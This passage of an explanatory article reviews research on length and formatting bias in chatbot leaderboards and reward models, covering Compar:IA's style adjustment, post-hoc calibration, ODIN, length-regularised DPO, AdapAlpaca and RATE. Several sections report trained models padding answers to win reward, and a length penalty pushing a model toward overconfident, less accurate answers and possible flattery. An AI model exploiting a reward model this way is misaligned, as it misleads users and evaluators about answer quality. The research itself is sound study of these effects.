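| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1% | Yes |
| Lists and tables | 2,956 | +7.8% | No |
| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% | No |

Widening the interval for all votes to reflect the smaller samples gives very rough ranges of +14% to +69% for advice and −28% to +8% for translation. The two effects probably differ, but the gap between them is exaggerated because they are the highest and lowest of nine estimates. The range for translation includes zero, so the data do not establish that bold type counts against a translation.

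The sorting is crude. Nobody has validated the keywords on this dataset, and about a third of the prompts fell into an "other" group that the table omits. Still, the pattern makes sense, because bold type can show where each piece of advice starts in an answer that has several, but it has no obvious use in a translation. An average can mislead even more clearly with code blocks, which had no detectable link with winning overall but went with higher odds of winning on coding requests (+13.1%) and lower odds on writing tasks (−6.1%).

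A leaderboard that uses one coefficient for all tasks will subtract too much for bold on some tasks and too little on others. Separate coefficients would require reliable task labels and would be much less precise for the rarer tasks. Estimates for bold also varied by subject, from +15.0% in education to +63.7% in politics and government, but those for the smaller subjects are too uncertain to rank.

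### Single questions and longer conversations

In 88.7% of the votes, the visitor had asked only one question. When the regression included only formatting, the effect of bold text was +30.1% in those votes and +7.4% in longer conversations. In the joint model, the effects were +15.8% and +3.1%. The effect of vocabulary variety fell only slightly, from +16.2% to +13.7%.

Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold and headings help most when a voter has little else to judge by, and matter less once the voter has seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. They cite Schneider and colleagues' 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies on teaching materials, in which such visual cues improved learning on average. If the same is true of chatbot answers, part of the preference for bold is genuine. But in the meta-analysis's closest test of the French researchers' idea, there was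 no sign that the benefit depended on how much the learner already knew.

Other explanations are possible. Visitors decide whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or may have found the first two answers equally good. The counting method could also contribute, because the study adds up bold phrases over the whole conversation, and a difference of ten is large after one answer but modest after six. This cannot be the full explanation, because length accumulates in the same way and its coefficient fell only from +10.9% to +7.7%.

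### How far the ranking moves

Adjusting for formatting alone leaves the ratings almost unchanged overall (the raw and adjusted ratings have a correlation of 0.985), but a few models move a long way. Mistral Large falls from third to 24th and Mistral Medium from second to 15th, while GPT-5.3 rises from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for all thirteen features moves 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. The open model gpt-oss-120b drops 48 places, and GPT-5.3 climbs 43.

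Even a small effect on votes can cause such jumps, because many models have nearly equal scores. The regression with formatting correctly predicts 63.5% of the votes it was fitted to, and the full version 64.2%. On compar:IA's ranking page, *From votes to a leaderboard*, the models in 13th to 27th place on 16 June 2026 were only 17 points apart. If those scores follow the usual scale, a model that typically uses half a standard deviation more bold text than its opponents would lose about 15 points under the formatting adjustment, enough to move it across most of that range.

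The June page gives a single Bradley-Terry score for each model and does not mention style. By 27 July the site was adjusting for length and formatting by default, though users could turn this off. The adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people who follow AI would find the adjusted order more believable, but Zilinskas and colleagues point out that they would be relying on earlier evaluations and personal impressions. The adjustment also lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro from 15th to 27th, below the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the Pro model scores much higher (154.90 against 140.33) on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

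### Seven capability benchmarks

For a systematic test, the researchers matched Compar:IA's models to benchmark scores from an archive run by the research group Epoch AI. They accepted only identical versions of a model and required at least ten matches per benchmark. This excluded SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, because it had only nine. They then calculated the rank correlation between each benchmark and each of the three versions of the ranking. To measure the uncertainty, they randomly resampled the matched models 10,000 times and recalculated the change in correlation from the raw ranking each time.

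| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting adjusted | Fully adjusted | Formatting minus raw, 95% interval | Full minus raw, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 | −0.079 to +0.054 | −0.199 to +0.005 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 | −0.063 to +0.035 | −0.223 to +0.011 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 | −0.223 to 0.000 | −0.527 to +0.035 |
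| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 | −0.485 to +0.097 | −0.412 to +0.272 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 | −0.367 to +0.209 | −0.806 to +0.182 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 | −0.149 to +0.073 | −0.364 to +0.022 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 | −0.314 to +0.199 | −0.192 to +0.549 |

The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it with all but Aider Polyglot. The seven formatting results are not independent, because the benchmarks share many of the same models and the Epoch index itself summarizes other benchmarks. Their agreement is therefore less striking than seven coin tosses landing the same way, which has a probability of about 1.6%. Every interval includes zero, although the one for FrontierMath only just does.

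The intervals based on ten to seventeen models are too wide to exclude much. The Epoch index covers 38 models and allows a more definite reading. Its correlation of 0.717 means that a model's places in the two orders typically differ by about eight. Even at the most favourable end of its interval, the formatting adjustment would reduce that difference by less than one place, so it probably does not bring the ranking of these 38 models much closer to measured capability. The interval for the full adjustment lies almost entirely below zero, so that adjustment is more likely to reduce agreement than to increase it.

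The 38 models in the test do not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, which moved furthest on the live leaderboard. The adjustment might be right about those two and make no difference to the rest, but the test cannot show whether it is right about them.

### LMArena's rankings

Zilinskas and colleagues also compared their rankings with LMArena's from 16 July 2026, which are based on votes from a much larger and more international group.

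| LMArena ranking | Raw | Formatting adjusted | Fully adjusted | Models compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, all languages | 0.792 | 0.800 | 0.710 | 49 |
| Style-controlled, all languages | 0.768 | 0.808 | 0.735 | 49 |
| Plain, French | 0.779 | 0.796 | 0.698 | 40 |
| Style-controlled, French | 0.701 | 0.773 | 0.693 | 40 |

Here the formatting adjustment raised the correlation in all four comparisons, but again by amounts that could be due to chance. The increase was largest against the two style-controlled rankings, as expected when both rankings adjust for similar features. Applying the same correction to two arenas can make them agree more closely whether it removes a bias or a genuine preference.

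The full adjustment lowered the agreement in all four comparisons. Agreement with the plain ranking for all languages fell by 0.082, and the interval for that change, −0.162 to −0.010, is the only one in either set of comparisons that excludes zero. Adjusting for vocabulary and sentence structure seems to remove something that voters in both arenas respond to, which could be a shared bias or a shared appreciation of better writing.

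### What agreement with a benchmark can establish

Even large, precisely measured differences would not have shown whether the adjustment removes a bias. Suppose two models give equally useful answers to everyday questions, but one is better at advanced mathematics and also uses more bold type. If bold type sways voters for no good reason, the raw ranking puts the model that is better at mathematics ahead, in agreement with the benchmark. The adjustment correctly ranks the two models as equal, but this lowers the ranking's correlation with the benchmark because the bias happened to favour the more capable model.

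More capable models may use more formatting on Compar:IA. A model's average use of bold, lists and headers has a correlation of 0.60 with its raw rating. This is consistent with capable models formatting more but does not show it, because formatting may have influenced the votes that produced the rating. If capable models do format more, formatting is a sign of capability, and a ranking adjusted to remove the effect of formatting will tend to follow benchmarks less closely.

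The opposite result would have been just as ambiguous. These benchmarks mostly measure the ability to solve difficult problems with checkable answers. Visitors to Compar:IA ask about school subjects, careers, health and cooking, among other things. A clear layout can make answers on these topics easier to use without making the model better at FrontierMath. An adjustment that removed the effect of layout might therefore bring the ranking closer to the benchmarks but make it less useful to the people who voted. According to Compar:IA's ranking page, the scores reflect subjective preferences and not factual accuracy, so a low correlation with a mathematics test does not prove that the ranking has failed.

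The comparison is evidence against a stronger claim sometimes made for style control, that removing the effect of style leaves a measure of substance. If that were true, we would expect the adjusted ranking to track tests of substance at least somewhat better than the unadjusted one, but there is no sign of this in the data. Compar:IA has not run an experiment that changes the formatting while keeping the content the same, which would be needed to tell whether voters favor formatting because of bias or because it is useful.

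### Publishing both rankings

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas fix their adjustments in advance and publish the raw ranking next to the adjusted ones. They also want arenas to say what each adjustment removes, and to present the adjustment as a choice, not as the recovery of a single correct order. Fixing the features beforehand matters because an operator who could add or drop vocabulary variety after seeing the results could move dozens of models by ten places.

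This seems the right policy given the evidence. A developer whose service displays plain text may want the adjusted ranking, while one whose users will see formatted answers may prefer the raw one. In July, GPT-5.3 was first in the default ranking and 47th in the raw one. A reader who sees both can tell that its position depends heavily on how one treats length and formatting.

Even when a model's rank barely changes after adjustment, features outside the regression may still have influenced it. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ranked fourth both with and without the adjustment, well above the higher-end Gemini 3.1 Pro. Visitors may find its answers better, or they may like its tone, which Compar:IA's adjustment does not measure.

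## Removing length and style from reward models

Adjusting a leaderboard's scores for length doesn't change the votes in its dataset. If a visitor chose a padded answer over a better short one, the dataset still lists the padded answer as the winner. A reward model trained on these votes can predict many of them by giving longer answers higher scores. Showing answers in random order keeps the model from learning a style preference from votes decided by position, but it can still learn to prefer longer answers because their lengths were not assigned at random.

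Training can also turn a slight preference for length into a large one. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, studied two public datasets in which people had preferred slightly longer answers. In dialogue, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Models trained on these preferences with DPO wrote answers about twice as long.

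### Subtracting the average reward for each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of a finished reward model without retraining it or collecting new labels. They write the reward for an answer as a sum,

observed reward = true reward + bias(length)

where the bias depends only on the answer's length in characters. To estimate the bias, they calculate the average reward that the model gives to answers of about the same length, and then they subtract it. This also removes the general level of the rewards, which does no harm because only the differences between answers matter.

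Suppose a reward model scores five answers, two of 100 words and three of 300. The last two columns give two possible sets of true rewards, both consistent with the observed scores.

| Answer | Words | Observed reward | Average for that length | Calibrated reward | True reward if length adds 2 points of bias | True reward if length adds 1 point of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
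| B | 100 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 300 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 300 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 300 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

If the bias is 2 points, the long answers are no better on average than the short ones. A, the better short answer, has the same observed reward as E, the worst long answer. After calibration, A ties with C and beats E by 2 points, as it does under the true rewards.

Answers vary in length, so the simplest version of the method averages the rewards of all answers within a certain distance of a given length. A large distance mixes answers with different amounts of bias, while a small one may include too few answers for a reliable average. Huang and colleagues set the distance to a quarter of the average length difference between paired answers, and leave a pair uncorrected if fewer than ten answers fall within it.

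Their preferred version replaces the average with locally weighted regression. For each answer, the software takes a fixed share of the dataset, such as the third that is closest in length, and fits a straight line to the rewards. Each neighbour has the weight

(1 − (distance / greatest distance)³)³

so an answer halfway to the edge of the neighbourhood counts for 0.67 and one at the edge counts for nothing. The height of the line at the answer's own length is the estimated bias. The software then repeats the fit, giving less weight to answers whose rewards lie far from the curve. Correcting 300,000 answers takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

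### If longer answers are better

In the last column of the table, length adds only 1 point of bias, and the long answers are also 1 point better on average. The observed rewards are the same as before, so the calibrated rewards are too, but now every long answer's calibrated reward is 1 point too low compared with the short ones. C should beat A but ties, and D should tie with A but loses. Comparisons between answers of the same length are still correct.

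The method therefore assumes that true quality does not vary systematically with length. Huang and colleagues require the difference between two answers' true rewards to average zero, whatever the answers' lengths. They acknowledge that this can fail, for instance if every prompt asks for a concise answer, and they add a constant, γ, that sets how much of the estimated bias to subtract. With γ = 0.5, the calibration would take 1 point off the long answers in the example instead of 2 and recover the true differences in the last column. But the analyst can't choose between 0.5 and 1 from the observed rewards alone, and needs other evidence about how much of the length effect people would want to keep.

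### The gain on RewardBench

Huang and colleagues tested the method on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. A reward model's score is its average accuracy over four categories: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The method raised the scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points.

That figure comes from combining the regression with a fixed length penalty, which subtracts 0.001 points from the reward per character. The regression alone gained 2.93 points, the simple local average 2.29 and the penalty alone 2.18. The penalty gained 2.75 points when the researchers first put every model's rewards on a common scale. The regression's advantage over a crude penalty is therefore small on this benchmark. However, the regression lowered the scores of only five of the 33 models, by at most about one point.

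A fixed penalty can fail completely when a reward model uses an unusual scale. Eurus-RM-7B gives rewards in the hundreds, so a length penalty of a point or two makes no difference. When Huang and colleagues used it to judge answers on AlpacaEval, asking the tested models for brief or detailed answers changed their win rates by 37.8% (standard deviation divided by mean), with or without the penalty. The regression reduced this to 11.8%.

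RewardBench favours corrections for length, since always picking the shorter answer gets 60% of its questions right, and 90% of its difficult chat questions. Its longer answers are worse on average, so the assumption about quality fails in the opposite direction from the example. The regression's gain was largest, at 3.14 points, with γ = 1.4, which subtracts more than the whole estimated effect and leaves the reward models with a slight preference for short answers. Some of the average gain of 3.11 points probably comes from the benchmark's bias towards short answers, and might not carry over to questions where detail helps.

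Huang and colleagues also calibrated the rewards for markdown, counting headers, lists and bold type, which gained 1.86 points. Correcting for length and markdown together gained 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone. They suggest this may be because the two features overlap and because the method gives them equal weight when looking for similar answers.

### Training with calibrated rewards

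A better test of a reward model is to train a language model with it. Huang and colleagues took five answers from a language model for each of about 60,000 instructions and scored them with a reward model. They then used DPO to train the language model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. The table shows two of their four combinations of language model and reward model.

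| Language model | Reward used for training | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | No training | 23.9% | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 41.8% | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | With length penalty | 50.0% | 1,989 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Calibrated | 51.4% | 1,867 | 61.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | No training | 47.0% | 1,521 | 63.7 |
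| Gemma-2-9B | Original | 63.2% | 2,106 | 55.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | With length penalty | 66.3% | 1,426 | 57.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Calibrated | 70.5% | 1,780 | 58.3 |

Calibration raised the length-controlled win rate by 7 to 10 points in all four combinations. This metric is AlpacaEval's estimate of how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's, so it rests on the same assumption as the correction, that length deserves no credit. If longer answers really are better, as in the last column of the example, training on calibrated rewards gives up some of that quality. The length-controlled win rate would barely reflect the loss, because it also removes the advantage of length. The rise suggests that the judge would prefer the new model's answers at equal length, but it doesn't show that readers are better off with the shorter answers.

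The length-controlled win rate is a poor guide to how much of the length effect to remove, because it gives length no credit and so will tend to be highest under the full correction. It rose steadily from 41.8% to 51.4% as Huang and colleagues raised γ from 0 to 1 for the Llama model in the table.

The last column of the results provides more independent evidence because it averages eight benchmarks that test abilities such as mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. Training lowered this average in every case, but less with calibrated rewards. Calibration recovered about two thirds of the loss for this Llama combination and a little over a third for Gemma. The plain length penalty scored within about a point of calibration in all four combinations and slightly higher in one.

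### Tests that avoid a length-corrected score

Some newer tests favour a length correction even more strongly. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a test set built from Arena's 140,000 conversations. It includes only pairs in which the voter preferred the shorter answer and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much markdown. A rule that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. The set can reveal a reward model that always scores the longer answer higher, but detecting one that penalises detail would require a matching set of pairs in which the voter preferred the longer answer.

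Another approach is to keep length steady and use an ordinary score. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) rescales rewards during reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and learns from their rewards. Ordinary training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With rescaling, the average ended at 1,178 tokens, while the score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Greater average length can't explain this gain, because length hardly changed on average. The comparison doesn't show whether readers would have valued some of the extra length that ordinary training produced.

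### ODIN's separate scores for length and quality

*ODIN* (February 2024), an earlier method by Lichang Chen, Chen Zhu and colleagues, corrects the reward model during training by giving it two outputs, one for length and one for quality. The model learns to predict which answer people chose from the sum of the two. An additional term in the training objective pushes the length output towards perfect correlation with the number of tokens and the quality output towards zero correlation. A second term keeps the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. The developer then discards the length output and trains the language model on the quality output.

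Post-hoc calibration can correct only the final score, while ODIN can change which features the reward model learns. Both make a similar assumption that quality is independent of length. ODIN's quality output is trained to exclude anything that correlates with length, including any part of quality that does.

ODIN used 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations ranked by volunteers, and reported accuracy separately for the two kinds of pair.

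| Reward model | All pairs | People chose the longer answer | People chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation between reward and length fell almost to zero (−0.03), and overall accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. People had chosen the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Together, these figures imply that ODIN still scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. Length, or something that goes with it, can evidently still influence the choice between two answers to the same prompt when the correlation is near zero.

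The team compared trained language models whose answers had about the same average length, so it needed no regression to predict the result at equal length. Eight college students preferred the ODIN-trained models to ones trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. But the students' guidelines listed brevity as a criterion, so they were not entirely neutral about length.

### A length term in direct preference optimisation

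Neither method applies directly to DPO when a developer trains on human labels, because there is no separate reward model to correct. Park and colleagues add a length term to the training formula itself:

P(chosen beats rejected) = logistic[ R(chosen) − R(rejected) + α × (len_chosen − len_rejected) ]

where R(y) = β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)). Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training would write answer y, π₀(y) is the same probability for the model before training, and β controls how far the two may drift apart. R acts as a reward, and training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

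Park and colleagues derive the formula by starting with a model that maximises its reward minus α points per token. They then work out what reward would make a given model optimal. That reward is R plus α times the answer's length, plus a constant that cancels out because it is the same for both answers.

Suppose α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer. The length term adds 0.5, so the chosen answer's predicted chance of winning is already 62% before any training, and the model's first adjustment is about a quarter smaller than in ordinary DPO. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, its predicted chance is only 38%, and the adjustment is about a quarter larger. The term resembles the one in Arena's style control, but the developer picks α, while Arena estimates its coefficient from the votes.

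In experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the new term kept answers close to their original length. With GPT-4 as the judge, the dialogue model scored slightly higher and the summary model slightly lower than with ordinary DPO, but neither difference was significant. Park and colleagues then compared runs whose answers had the same average length. Ordinary DPO could reach that length only by holding the model close to its starting point. The models with the length term had win rates nearly 20% better in dialogue and 15% better in summaries. Like the ODIN comparison, this one matches lengths without relying on a length-corrected score.

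They also found that the length bias was hard to detect in the training data. On the original human-ranked answers, the reward implied by ordinary DPO had little or no correlation with length. On answers written by the trained models, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the reward. Testing the reward only on the original answers could therefore have missed a bias that led the trained models to write very long ones.

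### Constructed pairs and the part of length worth keeping

Since 2025, several methods have used deliberately altered answers to teach reward models which differences should count. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has a language model rewrite an answer to change one quality that ought to matter, and labels the better version as the winner. Because the rewrite may accidentally change layout or length too, the method also pairs the two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. From these ties, a reward model can learn to give no credit for bullet points in an irrelevant answer, without learning to ignore them in a relevant one.

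*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) creates new preference pairs by rewriting the rejected answers in existing pairs to add a target bias, such as extra length, jargon or vagueness, and keeping the original chosen answers as the winners. Further training on these pairs reduced the reward models' excess preference for all five targeted features, most of all for jargon and vagueness. The study measures this excess against human preferences, which is a better target than no preference at all if people like some of the extra length. But the altered answer loses in every new pair, so too many such pairs could teach a reward model to dislike detail.

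*One Bias After Another* (2026) requires only that length not affect the reward when correctness is the same, which is a narrower goal than neutrality about length. Wordiness alone should then never lift a wrong answer above a right one. The study tests this on mathematics questions, because their solutions can vary in length and still be correct. Each test has a short correct answer, a long correct answer and an incorrect one. The correction finds a direction in the reward model's internal activity that tracks length and removes it. The study reports that this closes the gaps without lowering the model's ordinary accuracy. *CoLD* (2025) has a similar aim for reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. It estimates the effect of length with correctness held constant and subtracts only that effect.

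Mathematics problems have answer keys, so they also allow a test of length correction that doesn't depend on anyone's view of length. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trains a language model on the scores of another model, the critic, after removing different amounts of length bias. In the critic's data, long solutions were less often correct, so part of the link between length and score was accurate and worth keeping. The fully corrected version solved 29.2% of the problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, on the first attempt. A standard reinforcement-learning method that used every correctness label solved 25.0%. When the correction was too weak or too strong, the model's answers became longer or shorter, depending on which the remaining bias rewarded. Advice and explanations have no answer key, so a developer would need people's judgments to find the right strength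 of correction for them.

### New biases after a correction

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) retested Huang and colleagues' calibration on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four most advanced models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than the original one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five models ended up tending to score longer answers to the same problem higher, and for the same four the correlation was stronger than the original one.

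The pooling may explain both results. A reward model might give essays higher rewards than one-line facts, even though its scores do not depend on length among the answers to any single prompt. Longer answers would then receive higher rewards in the pooled data, so the calibration would subtract a length bias and leave the model favouring the shortest essay. If the longest answers were to difficult problems and received low rewards, the calibration would instead leave the model favouring longer answers. Since training compares answers to the same prompt, these errors affect what the language model learns.

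Calibration had a mixed effect on quality. Lamparth and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of several answers, with and without calibration. Calibration lowered the length-controlled win rate in two cases and raised it in two others, and in one case it cut accuracy on GSM8K by 3.6 points.

A successful length correction can also strengthen another presentation effect. In a second experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for each token from its reward. As they increased the penalty, the average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes. The researchers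 suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes up words, and that reward models tend to reward the confident tone that remains. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these problems.

Penalising length could also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for model and prompt. However, the rate of flattery did not change significantly in their training experiment.

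They also prove that no test on a fixed set of stored answers can rule out such side effects, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The same corrected reward model can improve one language model and harm another, because the two start out writing different answers. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, and none reported enough to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. Twelve showed better results from the trained model but did not report how all the other relevant features had changed.

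They advise training at least two different language models with the corrected rewards, then measuring the length, confidence and flattery of the answers as well as their correctness. They acknowledge that this can detect only a shift to a feature the tester measures.

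## Experiments that change presentation and keep the content

A regression coefficient for bold type can include the effect of anything that usually comes with bold, such as good organisation. Researchers can avoid this by running an experiment that randomly shows each answer with or without its bold type. Well-organised answers then lose their bold as often as badly organised ones, so on average any difference in votes comes from the bold. The researchers don't have to measure organisation, or even think of it.

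In the Compar:IA study, Zilinskas and colleagues used regression to adjust the ranking for formatting. The change in a model's rating correlated at −0.98 with the amount of formatting it used. The adjustment worked as designed, but they could not tell whether it had removed a bias or a sign of better answers.

These experiments need two versions of an answer that differ only in presentation, which are difficult to produce. Researchers have mostly asked language models to write the versions, and often to judge them too.

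### Desirability and information mass

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues argue that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. They split the quality Q that a judge sees in an answer into two parts:

Q ∝ D + H

D is desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, estimated as conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer the instruction doesn't already determine. Entropy rises with length, but much more slowly. It was 0.51 for GPT-4 answers averaging 146 words and 0.63 for answers averaging 913 words.

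To test the split, they had GPT-4 Turbo answer AlpacaEval's instructions under various prompts and judge each version against its own ordinary answers. A win rate of 50% means the prompt made no difference. In one experiment, they varied desirability and kept the entropy about the same. Prompts that asked for biased, contradictory, illogical or offensive answers lowered the win rate to well below 50%, while prompts that asked for relevance or logic raised it above 50%.

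Two versions in that experiment bear directly on length. One repeated the ordinary answer three times, and the other added trivia and digressions. Both lost to the ordinary answers, so GPT-4 Turbo did not reward length regardless of content. Repetition comes close to a pure test of length because it adds words without adding information. But it is also an obvious flaw, and the judge's penalty for it may have outweighed a preference for length. Llama3-8B, a much weaker judge, rated the repeated answers far more favorably.

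In the other experiment, the prompts changed how much information the answers contained. Answers that covered only the most important points won 16.0% of the time, and detailed ones won 65.8%. Answers written to a prompt that asked for relevance, logic and detail together won 70.2%.

In these results, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences depended on both parts. The prompts for brief and detailed answers changed the words and the information together, so the results do not show that length affects preferences only through information. The experiments also did not test whether the two parts' effects simply add together.

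### References of similar length

Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo answer the same instructions at five fixed lengths. The table shows how the answers at each length did against the ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Words requested | Average words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
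| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The raw win rate peaks at about 700 words and then falls, a reversal that AlpacaEval's length term cannot model. Between the last two rows, the length-controlled rate drops by 18 points, but the raw rate drops by only 4. Nearly all the answers in the last row were probably longer than the baseline's, so there is little data for the regression to estimate how they would do at equal length.

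Hu and colleagues' benchmark, AdapAlpaca, uses these five sets as reference answers. If a model writes a 250-word answer, the judge compares it with the reference of 200 to 400 words. This is a form of matching, but it discards no comparisons, because a reference exists for every length up to 1,000 words.

Hu and colleagues recruited 25 researchers and professionals from the technology industry to check the benchmark. Five of them judged each comparison, with the two answers in random positions. The table shows the win rates of three versions of GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

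| Version | People, ordinary baseline | LLM judge, ordinary baseline | Length-controlled | People, matched length | LLM judge, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Relevant, logical and detailed | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

With references of similar length, the win rate from the LLM judge was within about one point of the human win rate each time. With the ordinary baseline, the judge's figure was 3 to 5 points too high.

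The length-controlled rate estimates the result at equal length, so the human figures for matched lengths are a better target than those in the first column, where people judged answers of unequal length. Hu and colleagues therefore unfairly criticise the rate for missing the first-column figures by up to 24 points. It misses the matched-length figures by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points, which is still a good deal more than AdapAlpaca does.

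The human judges also reacted to brevity at least as strongly as the LLM judge. Going from concise to detailed answers raised ratings by about 450 points with people and 400 with GPT-4 Turbo. The improved correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena had suggested the opposite, that the LLM judge gave length more than double the weight that people did. But the human judges were 25 technology professionals, who may differ from Arena's visitors, and the detailed answers contained more information as well as more words.

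AdapAlpaca matches length only roughly for short answers. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers lost 70% of their comparisons with the same model's answers from the same length range. That range is 200 words wide, so a 40-word answer could be compared with a 150-word reference. Matching also made little difference to the concise answers of two weaker models. With human judges, Llama3-70B's win rate went from 5.7% to 7.2% and Qwen1.5-72B's from 9.2% to 8.6%, so those answers probably had faults other than brevity.

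The method also assumes that the references are equally good at every length, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. A model that has to write 900 words about a simple question will probably pad its answer, and a padded reference is easier to beat.

AdapAlpaca can still show how much of a training gain depends on length. Hu and colleagues tested TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO, which had made the answers roughly 40% longer. DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate from 3.6% to 8.3% on AlpacaEval and from 5.8% to 9.0% on AdapAlpaca. In rating points, matching answer lengths cut the gain from about 154 to 82 for this model and from 148 to 100 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Matching therefore removed about a third to a half of the apparent improvement.

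### Rewriting an answer twice

AdapAlpaca compares separately written answers, which can differ in many ways besides length. A more controlled comparison starts from a single answer and has a language model change one feature. But language models tend to tidy up whatever they rewrite, and if the rewritten version also has better grammar, a judge may prefer it for that reason.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. To measure what length does to a reward model's score, they ask GPT-4o to make a short answer longer and change nothing else. They then ask it to make the result shorter again. The original drops out, and they compare the two rewrites, which have both had the tidying:

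originally short: effect = R(rewritten once) − R(rewritten twice)

originally long: effect = R(rewritten twice) − R(rewritten once)

R is the score from the reward model. Averaging these differences over many answers gives the estimated effect.

Reber and colleagues tested the two-rewrite method on a feature that should have no effect: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing those two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the review to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. As more errors were added, the estimates from a single rewrite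 and from the original reviews moved further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it.

In another test, they measured the effect of length on a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative, where length should matter little. As they selected reviews with a stronger association between length and positive sentiment, the comparison without rewrites showed a growing effect of length, while the double-rewrite estimate again stayed near zero.

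The proof that the method works requires that the side effects of rewriting not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add the same amount to the reward whether or not the answer has the feature. Neither assumption is certain to hold for length. A model may add facts when it lengthens a text and drop some when it shortens one, in which case the side effects don't cancel.

Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers shows. They conclude that the length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of that comparison. In eight randomly chosen examples from the study, the longer version scored higher every time between the original and its first rewrite, by 0.019 on average. Between the two rewrites, the longer version scored higher in five of the eight, by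 an average of 0.002. Most of the apparent reward for length in these examples came from the tidying that accompanied rewriting, though eight answers are far too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

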